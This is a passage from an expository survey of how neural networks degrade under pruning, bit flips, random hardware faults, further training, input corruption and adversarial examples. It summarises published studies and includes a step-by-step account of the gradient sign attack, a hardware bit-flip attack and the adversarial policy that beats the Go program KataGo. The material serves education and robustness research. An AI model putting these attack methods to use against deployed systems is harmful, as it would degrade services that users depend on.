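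When *C* rises from 4 to 16, the damage from a lost weight falls from 0.25 to about 0.06. If *M* is 2, the same increase in *C* raises the damage from a stuck weight from about 12 to 60. More sharing reduces what is lost with each weight but spreads a stuck weight's false signal to more answers.

Distributed representation therefore protects a network against missing signals much better than against false ones. The damage to the rose network in the first section, and in most lesion studies, only removed signals. Much of the later evidence of sudden collapse comes from faults that make a value far too large.

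### What pruning shows

Pruning, the deliberate removal of weights or larger parts to make a network smaller and faster, looks like strong evidence of tolerance. The classic paper has a name that fits the subject: *Optimal Brain Damage*, by LeCun, Denker and Solla (1989). It estimates how much the training error will grow if one weight becomes zero:

increase in error ≈ ½ × curvature × weight²

The curvature measures how sharply the error rises as a weight moves away from its trained value. Suppose one weight is 0.1 with a curvature of 50, and another is 1.0 with a curvature of 0.1. Deleting the small weight raises the error by 0.25 and deleting the large one raises it by 0.05, so the larger weight should be deleted first. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the error and that the deleted weights do not affect one another. LeCun and colleagues deleted the weights with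 the lowest estimates from a network that read handwritten digits, retrained it, and repeated the procedure. The network kept its accuracy with far fewer weights.

Pruning is the opposite of a worst-case disturbance, because the engineer looks for the weights whose removal does the least harm, and retraining then repairs part of that harm. If a network still works without the least useful 40 per cent of its weights, those weights contributed little. It might still fail after losing a random 40 per cent, and Segee's networks show that it might fail after losing a single critical weight.

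*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites a 2023 finding that engineers can use the same method, deleting the smallest weights, to remove 30 to 50 per cent of the weights of large pretrained language models without retraining. Performance collapses once the share removed passes a sharp threshold.

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, cut blocks of consecutive layers out of open language models and briefly retrained the rest. In the best cases, scores on multiple-choice questions held up until about half of the layers were gone, then fell abruptly towards guessing. The retrained models' error in predicting the next word rose smoothly, even over the range where the scores dropped, so whether the degradation counts as graceful depends on the measure used. The structure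 of modern language models helps explain why they can lose so many layers. Each layer adds its result to a running total, so removing one takes away its contribution and leaves the rest of the total in place.

Damage can also affect some inputs much more than others, which an average score doesn't show. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) compared pruned image classifiers with the originals. Overall accuracy was almost the same, but the pruned networks did much worse on a small set of images, most of which were unusual examples of their class or hard even for people to label. On unusual images, the network's top choice probably has the smallest lead over the runner-up, so damage that slightly reduces every lead changes those classifications first.

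### One wrong bit

The most direct challenge to graceful degradation came from *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019), whose title plays on LeCun's. It examined what happens to 19 image classifiers when a single bit in memory changes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

The effect of flipping a bit in a weight depends on the bit's position. The networks stored each weight in a standard 32-bit format, with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (which sets the scale) and 23 for the remaining digits. If a weight is 0.15625, flipping one of the lowest digit bits changes it by less than 0.00001, which has no practical effect. Flipping the highest exponent bit changes it to about 5 × 10³⁷, which is large enough to overwhelm the effect of every other weight in the network.

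Hong and colleagues took eight small networks that read handwritten digits, flipped every bit of every parameter one at a time, and measured accuracy after each flip. Testing the larger networks this way would have taken too long (about 942 days for one of them), so for those they tested only the exponent bits, or only the highest exponent bit in a sample of 20,000 parameters. They called a parameter vulnerable if at least one flip in it lowered the network's accuracy by more than 10 per cent of its original value. In almost every network, 40 to 51 per cent of the parameters were vulnerable. Most of the networks (all 19, according to the paper's introduction) also had parameters in which one flip could lower accuracy by over 90 per cent.

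The proportion is close to a half because most of these networks use the ReLU activation function, which turns every negative value into zero. A huge positive weight passes on a huge signal, but the next ReLU usually blocks the signal from a huge negative weight. When Hong and colleagues used a function that lets negative values through, the vulnerable share in one small network rose from 50 to 99 per cent.

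Making that network wider did not help. The wider version had four times as many parameters, and half of them were still vulnerable, which agrees with El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's result on unlimited false signals. Dropout did not help much either. This common training technique switches off random units, much as Segee did, so it trains a network to tolerate missing signals rather than huge ones. Limiting signal strength worked far better. Capping every activation at 6 reduced the vulnerable share of parameters in one network from 47 to 3 per cent. Storing weights in a format with fewer bits, which cannot represent huge numbers, reduced the share to 1 or 2 per cent in the digit networks.

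Earlier work had found networks very robust to random errors. Hong and colleagues cite a test in which random errors corrupted 2,600 of 2.5 million parameters and reduced accuracy by no more than 5 per cent. The distinction between random and deliberate faults cannot fully explain the difference in results. If about 47 per cent of parameters have one dangerous bit among their 32, a random flip would hit a dangerous bit about 1.5 per cent of the time, and 2,600 random flips would hit about 38. The earlier test presumably used a number format or a type of error that kept the corrupted values small.

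Hong and colleagues showed that an attacker whose software shares a physical machine with the network can cause such memory faults on purpose, reducing its accuracy by up to 99 per cent.

### A few weights in a language model

A false signal of 10³⁷ would wreck almost any calculation, so failures caused by bit flips are evidence about number formats as much as about neural networks. Language models provide clearer evidence of fragility, because some of them collapse when a weight is set to zero, which introduces no extreme value.

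Yu and colleagues found these weights and named them super weights. They ran text through a model, looked for extreme spikes in its activations, and traced each spike to the weight that caused it. Subramanian and colleagues tried to replicate the result in July 2026. In five models, they set the weights at the positions Yu and colleagues had published to zero. In five others, which had no published positions, they set the two largest weights to zero. The table gives each model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions with four options, where guessing scores about 25 per cent.

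| Model | Weights set to zero | How chosen | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | Published positions | 60.6% | 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | Published positions | 73.3% | 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | Published positions | 81.9% | 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | Published positions | 80.3% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | Published positions | 80.8% | 25.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2 | Largest weights | 82.3% | 82.2% |
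| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 | Largest weights | 74.5% | 74.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | Largest weights | 66.3% | 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 2 | Largest weights | 76.8% | 76.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2 | Largest weights | 85.9% | 85.8% |

Losing just one of its about seven billion weights reduced Mistral-7B to guessing. OLMo-7B's multiple-choice scores held up better, but they understate the damage. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 9.6 to 42,024. (A perplexity of 10 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it had to choose between ten equally likely words.) A model with such high perplexity cannot write a sentence, but it can still often rank four given answers.

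Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the effect does not apply to all language models. Their experiment does not establish this, because only in the five unaffected models did they choose weights by size instead of by tracing activation spikes. They acknowledge that tracing spikes may find critical weights that a ranking by size misses. Llama-3-8B collapsed and its close relative Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not, which suggests the method as the cause at least as strongly as the model. The experiment does show that a very large weight need not be critical. Tracing spikes in the five unaffected models would settle whether the effect applies to them.

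In models that have super weights, the same weights play this role regardless of the input text. Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 text samples through OLMo-1B, and the same nine weights produced the largest spikes in every sample. All ten models in the table date from 2024 or earlier and are small by the standards of 2026. Outsiders cannot run the test on the leading commercial models because their weights are secret.

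These are the same kind of critical weights that Segee described, but in networks millions of times larger. They also mean that, depending on how the removed weights are chosen, the same language model can lose a third of its weights without harm or be destroyed by the loss of one.

### Random faults in language models

A user who worries about hardware wants to know what random faults do, because a cosmic ray would hit a super weight only by chance. Three studies from 2026 measured the effects of random faults, each at a different level of the machine.

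Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, tested three language models of about 4 to 8.5 billion parameters on 13 kinds of task, flipping one random bit in each run. Each flip changed either a stored weight or an intermediate result. Averaged over the three models, accuracy fell by at most 4.25 percentage points on multiple-choice tasks and 5.01 points on tasks that require writing out a solution. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, for example, a fault in the step that produces the answer lowered accuracy from 83.7 to 79.5 per cent.

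The four-point decline is an average over many separate runs. In most runs the fault changed nothing, but in roughly one in 20 it turned a right answer into a wrong one. The user of such a run gets a complete failure on that question, with no sign that anything has happened.

Huang and colleagues also found that errors in the early and middle layers mostly faded, because later layers add their own contributions and bring values back into a normal range. Errors in the last three or four layers have too few layers after them to fade this way. Within a layer, the most fragile component was the one that compresses a wide intermediate result back to the model's normal width. Subramanian and colleagues found that most of the largest weights are in this same component, which suggests that computation is less evenly distributed there than elsewhere.

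Average losses can also hide rare but severe failures. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) flipped three in every 10,000 bits of the main weights of OPT-125M, a small language model. Each of these weights is stored in eight bits, so the flips altered roughly one weight in 400. In most of the 500 trials, each with a different random choice of bits, the model's perplexity stayed close to normal. It passed 100 in 26 trials (5.2 per cent) and reached 6,442 in the worst case.

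In the typical trial, damage to a quarter of a per cent of a model's weights had little effect, which is consistent with graceful degradation. But 26 of the 500 trials ended in collapse. Because all the trials did about the same amount of damage, these collapses are hard to explain if every weight makes a similarly small contribution. Liu and Chen therefore tested the flipped bits in some of the collapsed models one by one, and found single bits that could reproduce the collapse on their own.

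In the cases they traced, these bits belonged to weights that receive their input from the same channel, number 706. A channel is one position in the list of numbers that passes between layers. Most neighbouring channels had values between −0.2 and 0.2, while channel 706 reached about 6. A weight multiplies its input, so the same error does at least 30 times as much damage in a weight on channel 706 as in a weight on an ordinary channel.

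Liu and Chen's remedy tests the explanation. Before each layer, they mix the channels together with a rotation, and they apply the opposite rotation to the weights so that the result stays the same. A value of 6 on one channel, mixed evenly over 100 channels, becomes 0.6 on each, so no single weight receives an extreme input. They then saw no collapses in tests of 1,000 random trials. The change requires less than 1 per cent more storage and makes the model run somewhat slower. The trained model was less distributed than the textbook picture, and making it more distributed gave it the expected tolerance to damage.

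In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) injected random bit flips into the instructions of the graphics processor, the chip that runs the model, while six small language models were running. They sorted the outcomes into three groups: no effect, a silently changed output, and a crash. The share of runs that went wrong rose from 21.7 per cent with one fault to 85.6 per cent with eight.

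Chai and colleagues describe this as severe degradation with accumulating errors, but the numbers are almost exactly what independent faults would produce. If each fault has a 21.7 per cent chance of causing trouble, the chance that at least one of eight does so is 1 − 0.783⁸, or 85.9 per cent. On this evidence, earlier faults do not make the model noticeably more vulnerable to later ones.

A neural network in use can fail abruptly and visibly because part of it is ordinary software. Some instructions calculate activations, and others calculate where in memory to find the next number. An error in an address often makes the processor try to read memory it isn't allowed to access, and the program stops with an error message. As the number of faults increased, such crashes became the most common outcome, while silent errors grew slowly or levelled off, probably because many runs crashed before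 they could produce a wrong answer.

The silent errors came mainly from floating-point calculations. Flipping the highest exponent bit silently changed the output in about 24 per cent of runs for two of the model families, while flipping low bits did so in fewer than 1 per cent. Chai and colleagues counted any difference in the output text as an error, even a harmless change of wording, so their rates can't be compared with losses of accuracy. Larger models resisted faults better than smaller ones of the same design.

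### Damage by further training

A network can also lose what it has learned without any fault, because every round of training changes weights that may store the results of earlier training.

Catastrophic interference is the abrupt loss of earlier learning when a network trains on something new. McCloskey and Cohen (1989) demonstrated it in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*. They taught a network the 17 addition problems that involve the number one (1 + 1 through 9 + 1 and 1 + 2 through 1 + 9), then trained it on the 17 that involve the number two. The network learned the new problems easily, but after a single pass through them it could no longer answer the old ones properly. Many of its answers were closer to a wrong number than to the right one.

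A network with two connections can show how learning one item disrupts another. Suppose that item A uses both connections and should give +1, while item B uses only the second and should give −1. Training on A alone sets both weights to 0.5, so A gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Training on B alone then moves the second weight to −1. This makes B correct but changes A's output to 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which has the wrong sign. Weights of 2 and −1 would get both items right, and training on A and B in alternation would reach them. Training on B alone does not, because B's error doesn't depend on A.

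French (1999) concluded in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* that networks generalise and cope with degraded input because different items share the same weights, and that this sharing is also the root cause of catastrophic interference. If each item had its own weights, as each gangster in the Jets and Sharks network has his own unit, learning a new item would leave the old ones alone, but most of the benefits of sharing would disappear. If French is right, a network that degrades gracefully will be subject to some catastrophic interference, however well it is engineered.

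New training need not cause much forgetting if the data mix old and new, and developers of language models mix an enormous range of text in the main phase of training. Forgetting becomes a problem again in fine-tuning, when they train the finished model further on a narrow task. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared two ways of doing this. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates given answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and training strengthens the successful ones. At similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved much more of the model's earlier ability. The model forgot more when its answers to the new task had moved further from those of the original model. Forgetting in this study was a matter of degree, and developers can limit it by choosing a method that shifts the model's answers less.

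It also matters which weights change. Besides deleting super weights, Subramanian and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-1B on the science questions while keeping nearly all of its weights fixed. When they trained only the 4,096 top-ranked super weight positions, accuracy on new questions of the same kind fell from 60.7 to 26.3 per cent, close to guessing. Training just 100 of them also had this effect. The error on the training examples still fell, so a developer who watched only that number would have thought the training was going well.

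When Subramanian and colleagues trained 4,096 randomly chosen positions in the same layers, accuracy rose to 64.2 per cent, although they ran this comparison only once, on one model. It rose to 66.9 per cent with LoRA, a popular method that makes small, coordinated changes across whole weight matrices. Training only the positions that mattered most gave the worst result. They suggest this is because the rest of the network depends on those positions' exact values. Some of the trained weights changed by as much as 31 per cent, while the weights around them stayed fixed.

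## Random noise and deliberately chosen changes to the input

Experimenters can also leave the network intact and alter its input. They set a limit on how far the input may change, then count the wrong answers. Random changes often produce results that look like graceful degradation, but the accuracy of most networks collapses when a search picks the most harmful change within a comparable limit.

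### Corrupted photographs

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a widely used test of how networks handle random corruption. They took photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 classes, and applied 15 kinds of corruption, including sensor noise, motion blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, each at five strengths from almost harmless to severe. The networks they tested had been trained only on clean photographs.

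Counting errors on the corrupted images isn't enough to measure how gracefully a network degrades. Suppose network A misclassifies 40 per cent of clean images and 60 per cent of corrupted ones, while network B misclassifies 20 and 45 per cent. B is better on both, but corruption costs it 25 points and costs A only 20. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore use two scores. Both compare a network with AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012:

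corruption error = errors on corrupted images / AlexNet's errors on them

relative corruption error = increase in errors under corruption / AlexNet's increase

They calculate each score for every kind of corruption, express it as a percentage and take the average.

| Network | Errors on clean images | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 |
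| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

ResNet-50 made far fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images, but only because it made fewer errors on clean ones. Corruption raised its error rate slightly more than AlexNet's, and Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had "barely changed" between the two. The ResNeXt networks, which combine more parallel features, did better, and the increase in error rate for the larger one was about a fifth smaller than for AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich suggested that greater redundancy and capacity make large networks more stable, which is close to what advocates of neural networks argued in the 1980s.

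Both scores combine results from all five severities, so we can't tell from them whether accuracy falls gradually or suddenly. The same researchers also tested how often a network's individual answers change over a sequence of more than 30 frames, each slightly different from the last. When the frames gradually changed the scale of the picture, ResNet-18 changed its answer between neighbouring frames 15.6 per cent of the time.

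A paper quoted in *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that ImageNet-C underestimates robustness in many applications, because it treats every corrupted image as the network's first encounter with that corruption. But a camera in fog takes thousands of foggy pictures, and a system could adapt to them.

### People and networks on the same images

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) tested people and three well-known image classifiers on the same distorted photographs. They used twelve kinds of distortion, most at seven or eight strengths. Participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or bottle. The data set contains 82,880 human trials.

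People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. People were more robust to every other distortion, by a small margin for low contrast and a larger one for noise, blur and rotation. As the distortion grew, people continued to spread their guesses over all 16 categories, while the networks' guesses became increasingly concentrated in a few. In strong noise, ResNet-152 classified almost every image as "bottle".

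Geirhos and colleagues then trained new networks on distorted images. Each network outperformed people on the distortion it was trained on. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount, look much alike to people. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did no better than chance on uniform noise.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) got a more encouraging result in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. Training an ImageNet classifier with Gaussian noise, in which small shifts are more common than large ones, raised its accuracy on impulse noise, the colour version of salt-and-pepper, from 38.0 to 66.4 per cent, but lowered its accuracy on fog by six points. One possible reason for the difference is that Geirhos and colleagues also made their images grey and cut the contrast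 to 30 per cent before adding uniform noise. In both studies, though, tolerance of one random disturbance was a poor predictor of tolerance of another.

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), members of the same group concluded that newer networks had narrowed the gap but not closed it.

### Typos and rephrased questions

A sentence has no pixels to shift by a fixed amount, so testers of language models use typing errors, odd spacing, paraphrases and extra text instead. (The nearest equivalent for hand-written programs is fuzz testing, which feeds them random input.)

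*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) describes a program that makes realistic typos based on each language's keyboard layout, and reports tests of 18 open models at several levels of corruption. Small and large models both lost noticeable accuracy, and adding more worked examples to the prompt did not make them more robust.

Commercial models have the same weakness. In *Brittlebench* (2026), typos and spacing changes lowered accuracy by several points even in the largest models tested. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading commercial model of late 2025, lost about as much as the open models did, though padding the prompt affected it little. Searching for changes that cause errors can lower accuracy much more.

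An average can still hide unstable answers. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) reports a test of whether four open models hold their position or give in when a user challenges it. The testers put each case to a model in three wordings, and agreement between the outcomes was only moderate for all four models, even where the broad ranking of models was stable.

### A search for the smallest harmful change

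Small random changes rarely alter what an image classifier sees, and researchers expected the same of small changes in general. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found otherwise. They took an image that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label, and looked for the smallest change that would make the network output that label. An exact search is too hard, so they minimised a sum instead:

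*c* × size of the change + network's error with respect to the wrong label

The first term favours small changes, and the second favours changes that produce the wrong answer. The number *c* sets the balance between them, and the experimenter adjusts it to find a small change that still produces the wrong answer.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports that small, deliberately chosen changes caused every network studied to misclassify every image tried. Such changes made AlexNet label a varied set of photographs "ostrich". The average change was 0.0065 per pixel on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which is less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image.

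In their tests on handwritten digits, a network with two hidden layers of 100 units each made no errors on its training images. Gaussian noise with a typical size of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors either, and noise of 0.3 caused 5 per cent. In a separate demonstration, noise of 1.0 made the digits hardly readable, yet accuracy was still 51 per cent. Accuracy thus declined gradually over a wide range of random noise, whereas a deliberately chosen change with an average size of only 0.058 reduced the network's accuracy to zero.

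Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in linear classifiers, which have no hidden layer. The most accurate of these failed at a change of 0.062, about the same size as for the deep networks. Forcing the weights to stay very small raised this to 0.14, but it also raised the classifier's error rate on ordinary test images from 7.4 to 20 per cent.

### The gradient sign method

The search by Szegedy and colleagues was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a method that needs only one step and uses the same calculation as training.

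Training relies on a number called the loss, which is high when the network's answer is wrong. For each weight, an efficient procedure called backpropagation works out how fast the loss would rise or fall if the weight increased slightly. The list of these rates is the gradient, and training moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and ask the same question about each pixel:

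1. Feed the image to the network and calculate the loss for the correct label.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel.
3. Keep only the sign of each rate, plus or minus.
4. Raise every pixel with a plus by a small amount ε, and lower every pixel with a minus by ε.

altered image = image + ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to the image)

For example, a classifier might take three pixels, *a*, *b* and *c*, and compute the score 2*a* − 3*b* + *c*. It labels the image "cat" if the score is above zero and "dog" otherwise. An image of a cat with pixel values 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8 scores 1.2 − 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.1. The loss rises as the score falls, so the attacker lowers *a* and *c* and raises *b*. Moving each pixel by ε lowers the score by ε × (2 + 3 + 1) = 6ε. With ε = 0.1 the score is 0.5, and the label is still "cat". With ε = 0.2 the score is −0.1, and the label changes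 to "dog".

With only three pixels, ε has to be large, but a tiny ε is enough with thousands of pixels, as with the 10,000-feature score in the section on theory. In a network with several layers, the gradient changes as the image changes, so a single step may miss the worst direction. Stronger attacks take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried the one-step method on several classifiers. "Confidence" in the table is the average probability that each classifier assigned to its wrong answers.

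| Classifier | Images | ε | Wrong answers | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (softmax) | Handwritten digits | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Deep (maxout) | Handwritten digits | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Deep (convolutional maxout) | Small colour photographs | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Radial basis function | Handwritten digits | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

A change of 0.25 to every pixel of a digit is visible, although people can still read the digit. Changes to full-size photographs can be much smaller and still alter a classifier's output. GoogLeNet classified an ImageNet photograph differently when ε was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

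The radial basis function network in the last row of the table did best, as such networks also did in Segee's damage experiments. An altered image barely activates any of their units. The network still misclassified more than half of the altered images, but its confidence in those mistakes was 1.2 per cent, compared with 60.6 per cent on clean images. However, such networks generalise poorly, and Goodfellow and colleagues could not train deeper versions well.

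### Why such small changes work

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets scattered among the normal images, like the rational numbers among the reals. Every image would have a pocket nearby, but each pocket would be too small for random noise to hit.

Goodfellow and colleagues rejected this. They argued that modern networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear scores, and that designers choose nearly linear networks because they are easier to train. If they were right, the direction of a change should matter more than the exact point it reaches. They tested this by steadily increasing ε along one direction. The scores for the ten digits moved in nearly straight lines, and once the answer became wrong, it stayed wrong over a wide range. Adversarial examples therefore fill broad regions, which random noise misses because it almost never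 points in the right direction.

Near-linearity explains how many small changes add up, but not why a network gives weight to cues so faint that a tiny change can reverse them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that it does so because these cues help it predict the correct label. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does after an attacker makes the most harmful change allowed. A useful feature that loses this correlation under attack is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that helps, whether or not it is robust.

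Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They took each training image, for example a dog, chose another class at random, for example "cat", and altered the image slightly so that an ordinary network classified it as a cat. Then they labelled it "cat". To a human, the resulting training set looked like normal pictures with wrong labels. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones.

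The new network scored 63.3 per cent, compared with 95.3 per cent after normal training. It should have scored around 10 per cent if the alterations had reflected only meaningless quirks of the first network. The faint patterns that made the first network classify a dog as a cat were evidently also present in real pictures of cats.

Any visible cat-like features added to the altered images are unlikely to explain this result. In a second version of the experiment, Ilyas and colleagues chose the new class by a fixed rule instead of at random, so that, say, every dog was relabelled "cat". A network that relied on visible features would learn to call dogs cats and would do worse than chance on normal pictures, but the new network got 43.7 per cent of them right.

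The section on theory left open whether trained networks rely on more weak cues than a person would write into a program. This experiment is good evidence that they rely on cues that people can't see. Unlike shortcuts, which stop working when conditions change, these cues remain valid on new images from the same source until somebody tampers with them.

Not every adversarial example fits this account. Ilyas and colleagues mention that Preetum Nakkiran had constructed some that do not exploit useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots in a particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) goes further and disputes that the non-robust cues should be called features.

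### What errors in noise predict

Ford and colleagues asked a different question: given how often a network errs in random noise, how close should one expect the nearest adversarial example to be? For a flat decision boundary, the answer is exact:

distance to the nearest error = σ × *z*

Here σ is the typical size of the noise in each pixel value, and *z* depends only on the error rate. For an error rate of 1 per cent, *z* is 2.33, because a normally distributed quantity is more than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean 1 per cent of the time. A network with that error rate at σ = 0.1 must therefore have an error at a distance of 0.23. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a typical noisy copy lies 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far.

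Real networks came close to this prediction. In one example, Ford and colleagues added noise to a photograph of a panda, and an ImageNet classifier labelled 0.1 per cent of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The copies were at a distance of about 31.4 from the original. The formula predicts that the nearest image with that label is at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. The decision boundary was therefore roughly flat at this scale, which is the condition that Fawzi and colleagues' theorem assumes but can't prove.

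The same formula explains why noise tests produce smooth curves. Suppose an image lies 0.23 from a flat boundary. The chance that noise causes an error is about one in 600,000 at σ = 0.05, 1 per cent at 0.1, 12 per cent at 0.2 and 28 per cent at 0.4. An attacker who searches for a damaging change always fails if the change must be smaller than 0.23 and always succeeds if it can be slightly larger, so the same boundary produces an abrupt jump in the error rate.

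Ford and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are to be expected once a network makes any errors on noisy images. They proved part of this for classifiers with boundaries of any shape, with a theorem that sets an upper limit on the typical distance from a noisy image to the nearest error. For clean images, they observed the link but did not prove it, and they found an exception in a digit classifier that had become more resistant to small worst-case changes without improving on noisy images.

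Ford and colleagues' account fits well with the other two. A network that has learned many faint cues and adds them up almost linearly will make occasional errors in heavy noise and have adversarial examples nearby. Ford and colleagues shift attention to the noise errors, which are much easier to measure. They also give a quick check on proposed defences, which is whether they reduce errors in noise. Several defences that were reported to work but later failed had not reduced these errors either.

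### Training against the attack

The main defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the network throughout training and teaches it the correct labels for the altered images. When Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to normal and altered digits in training, the error rate under their one-step attack fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. The network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4 per cent. Training with random changes of the same size barely helped, leaving the error rate under attack at 86.2 per cent or more.

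Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the one-step attack with a many-step one, which became the standard method. They argued that a network that withstands this attack should withstand any other gradient-based attack. Two years later, Ford and colleagues wrote that of the hundreds of published papers on defences, Madry's was the only one they knew of whose results a third party had confirmed.

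With digits, adversarial training slightly improved accuracy on normal images, but on harder tasks it tends to reduce it. The work of Ilyas and colleagues suggests that this happens because a network that has to ignore non-robust cues loses real information. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that the trade-off is unavoidable in a simple setting. They add that in other, very similar settings a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training fails to find it. It is therefore unclear how much of the loss is inevitable for real photographs.

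Progress is easiest to follow on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defended networks with a fixed set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 networks in the leaderboard's main CIFAR-10 category, where the attacker may change each pixel value by at most 8/255, about 3 per cent of the full range. *Auto-ART* (2026) gives scores from March 2026 for some of them. One network classifies 88.74 per cent of normal images correctly and 66.10 per cent under attack. Another scores 93.69 per cent on normal images and 63.89 per cent under attack.

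Normally trained networks classify about 95 per cent of these images correctly, so the defences lower accuracy by roughly two to seven points, although the networks also differ in design and training data. The selected networks date from 2020 to 2023, and the leaderboard includes some from 2024 that may do better. A change that people would barely notice still makes the first network misclassify a quarter of the images it otherwise gets right. The 2013 search found such a change for every image.

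Defended networks degrade fairly gradually as the limit grows. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that adversarially trained networks of one small design had an accuracy under attack of 46.95 per cent with a limit of 8/255, 33.30 per cent at 12/255, 22.29 per cent at 16/255 and 11.48 per cent at 32/255. Guessing would give 10 per cent. This gradual decline is consistent with the cliff, because the images differ in their distance from the boundary, much as the ten memories in the first section differed in their leads.

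Adversarial training also doesn't protect against every other disturbance. Ford and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network handled noise and blur better than an ordinary one, but it was right on only 55.3 per cent of images with severely altered contrast, compared with 85.7 per cent for the ordinary network.

### A superhuman Go program and a weak opponent

In the board game Go, an opponent can make only legal moves but can search among them for the ones that do the most harm. KataGo is a Go program that plays better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97 per cent of their games.

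The opponent won by leading KataGo into positions where KataGo made serious blunders, not by playing Go well. Human experts can learn the method and use it without a computer's help to beat superhuman programs consistently. The method also worked against other strong Go programs without further training.

Games against normal opponents, even strong ones, revealed little of this weakness. KataGo is superhuman in the positions that arise when both sides try to play well, but it almost always loses from a kind of position that good players have no reason to create.

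Attempts to repair the weakness have had limited success. It involves cyclic groups, which are stones connected in a closed ring. KataGo's developers added training against it, and *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) cites an announcement that the program "should be partially resistant to cyclic groups now". Other researchers proposed a different network design as a defence. Wang and colleagues found that the core weakness persisted even in versions of KataGo trained against their attack. Go should be a favourable case for repair, because the rules are fixed and a program can generate as many practice games as it needs.

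Deliberately constructed inputs still defeat the training of language models as well.

### Are worst cases a fair test?

A sceptic can reply that the chance of sensor noise pushing every pixel of an image in the most harmful direction is effectively zero, so a network could work for decades without receiving an adversarial example. Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that research on speech recognition has long concentrated on street noise and background chatter for this reason.

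An attacker does not always need complete access to the network, because adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another. This weakens the reply. Szegedy and colleagues split a set of digits in half and trained different networks on each half. Changes designed for one network fooled a network trained on the other half only 5 to 8 per cent of the time. When the researchers enlarged the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel, the rate rose to between 22 and 50 per cent. Random noise of the larger size caused errors in less than 3 per cent of cases.

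An attacker can therefore build a substitute network and design the attack on that instead. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this transfer to cues that networks share. The network designs that learned most from the researchers' seemingly mislabelled pictures were also fooled most often by transferred attacks. Combining networks helps little for the same reason. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve networks from different random starting points and averaged their outputs, but the group still had an error rate of 87.9 per cent under an attack designed against just one of them.

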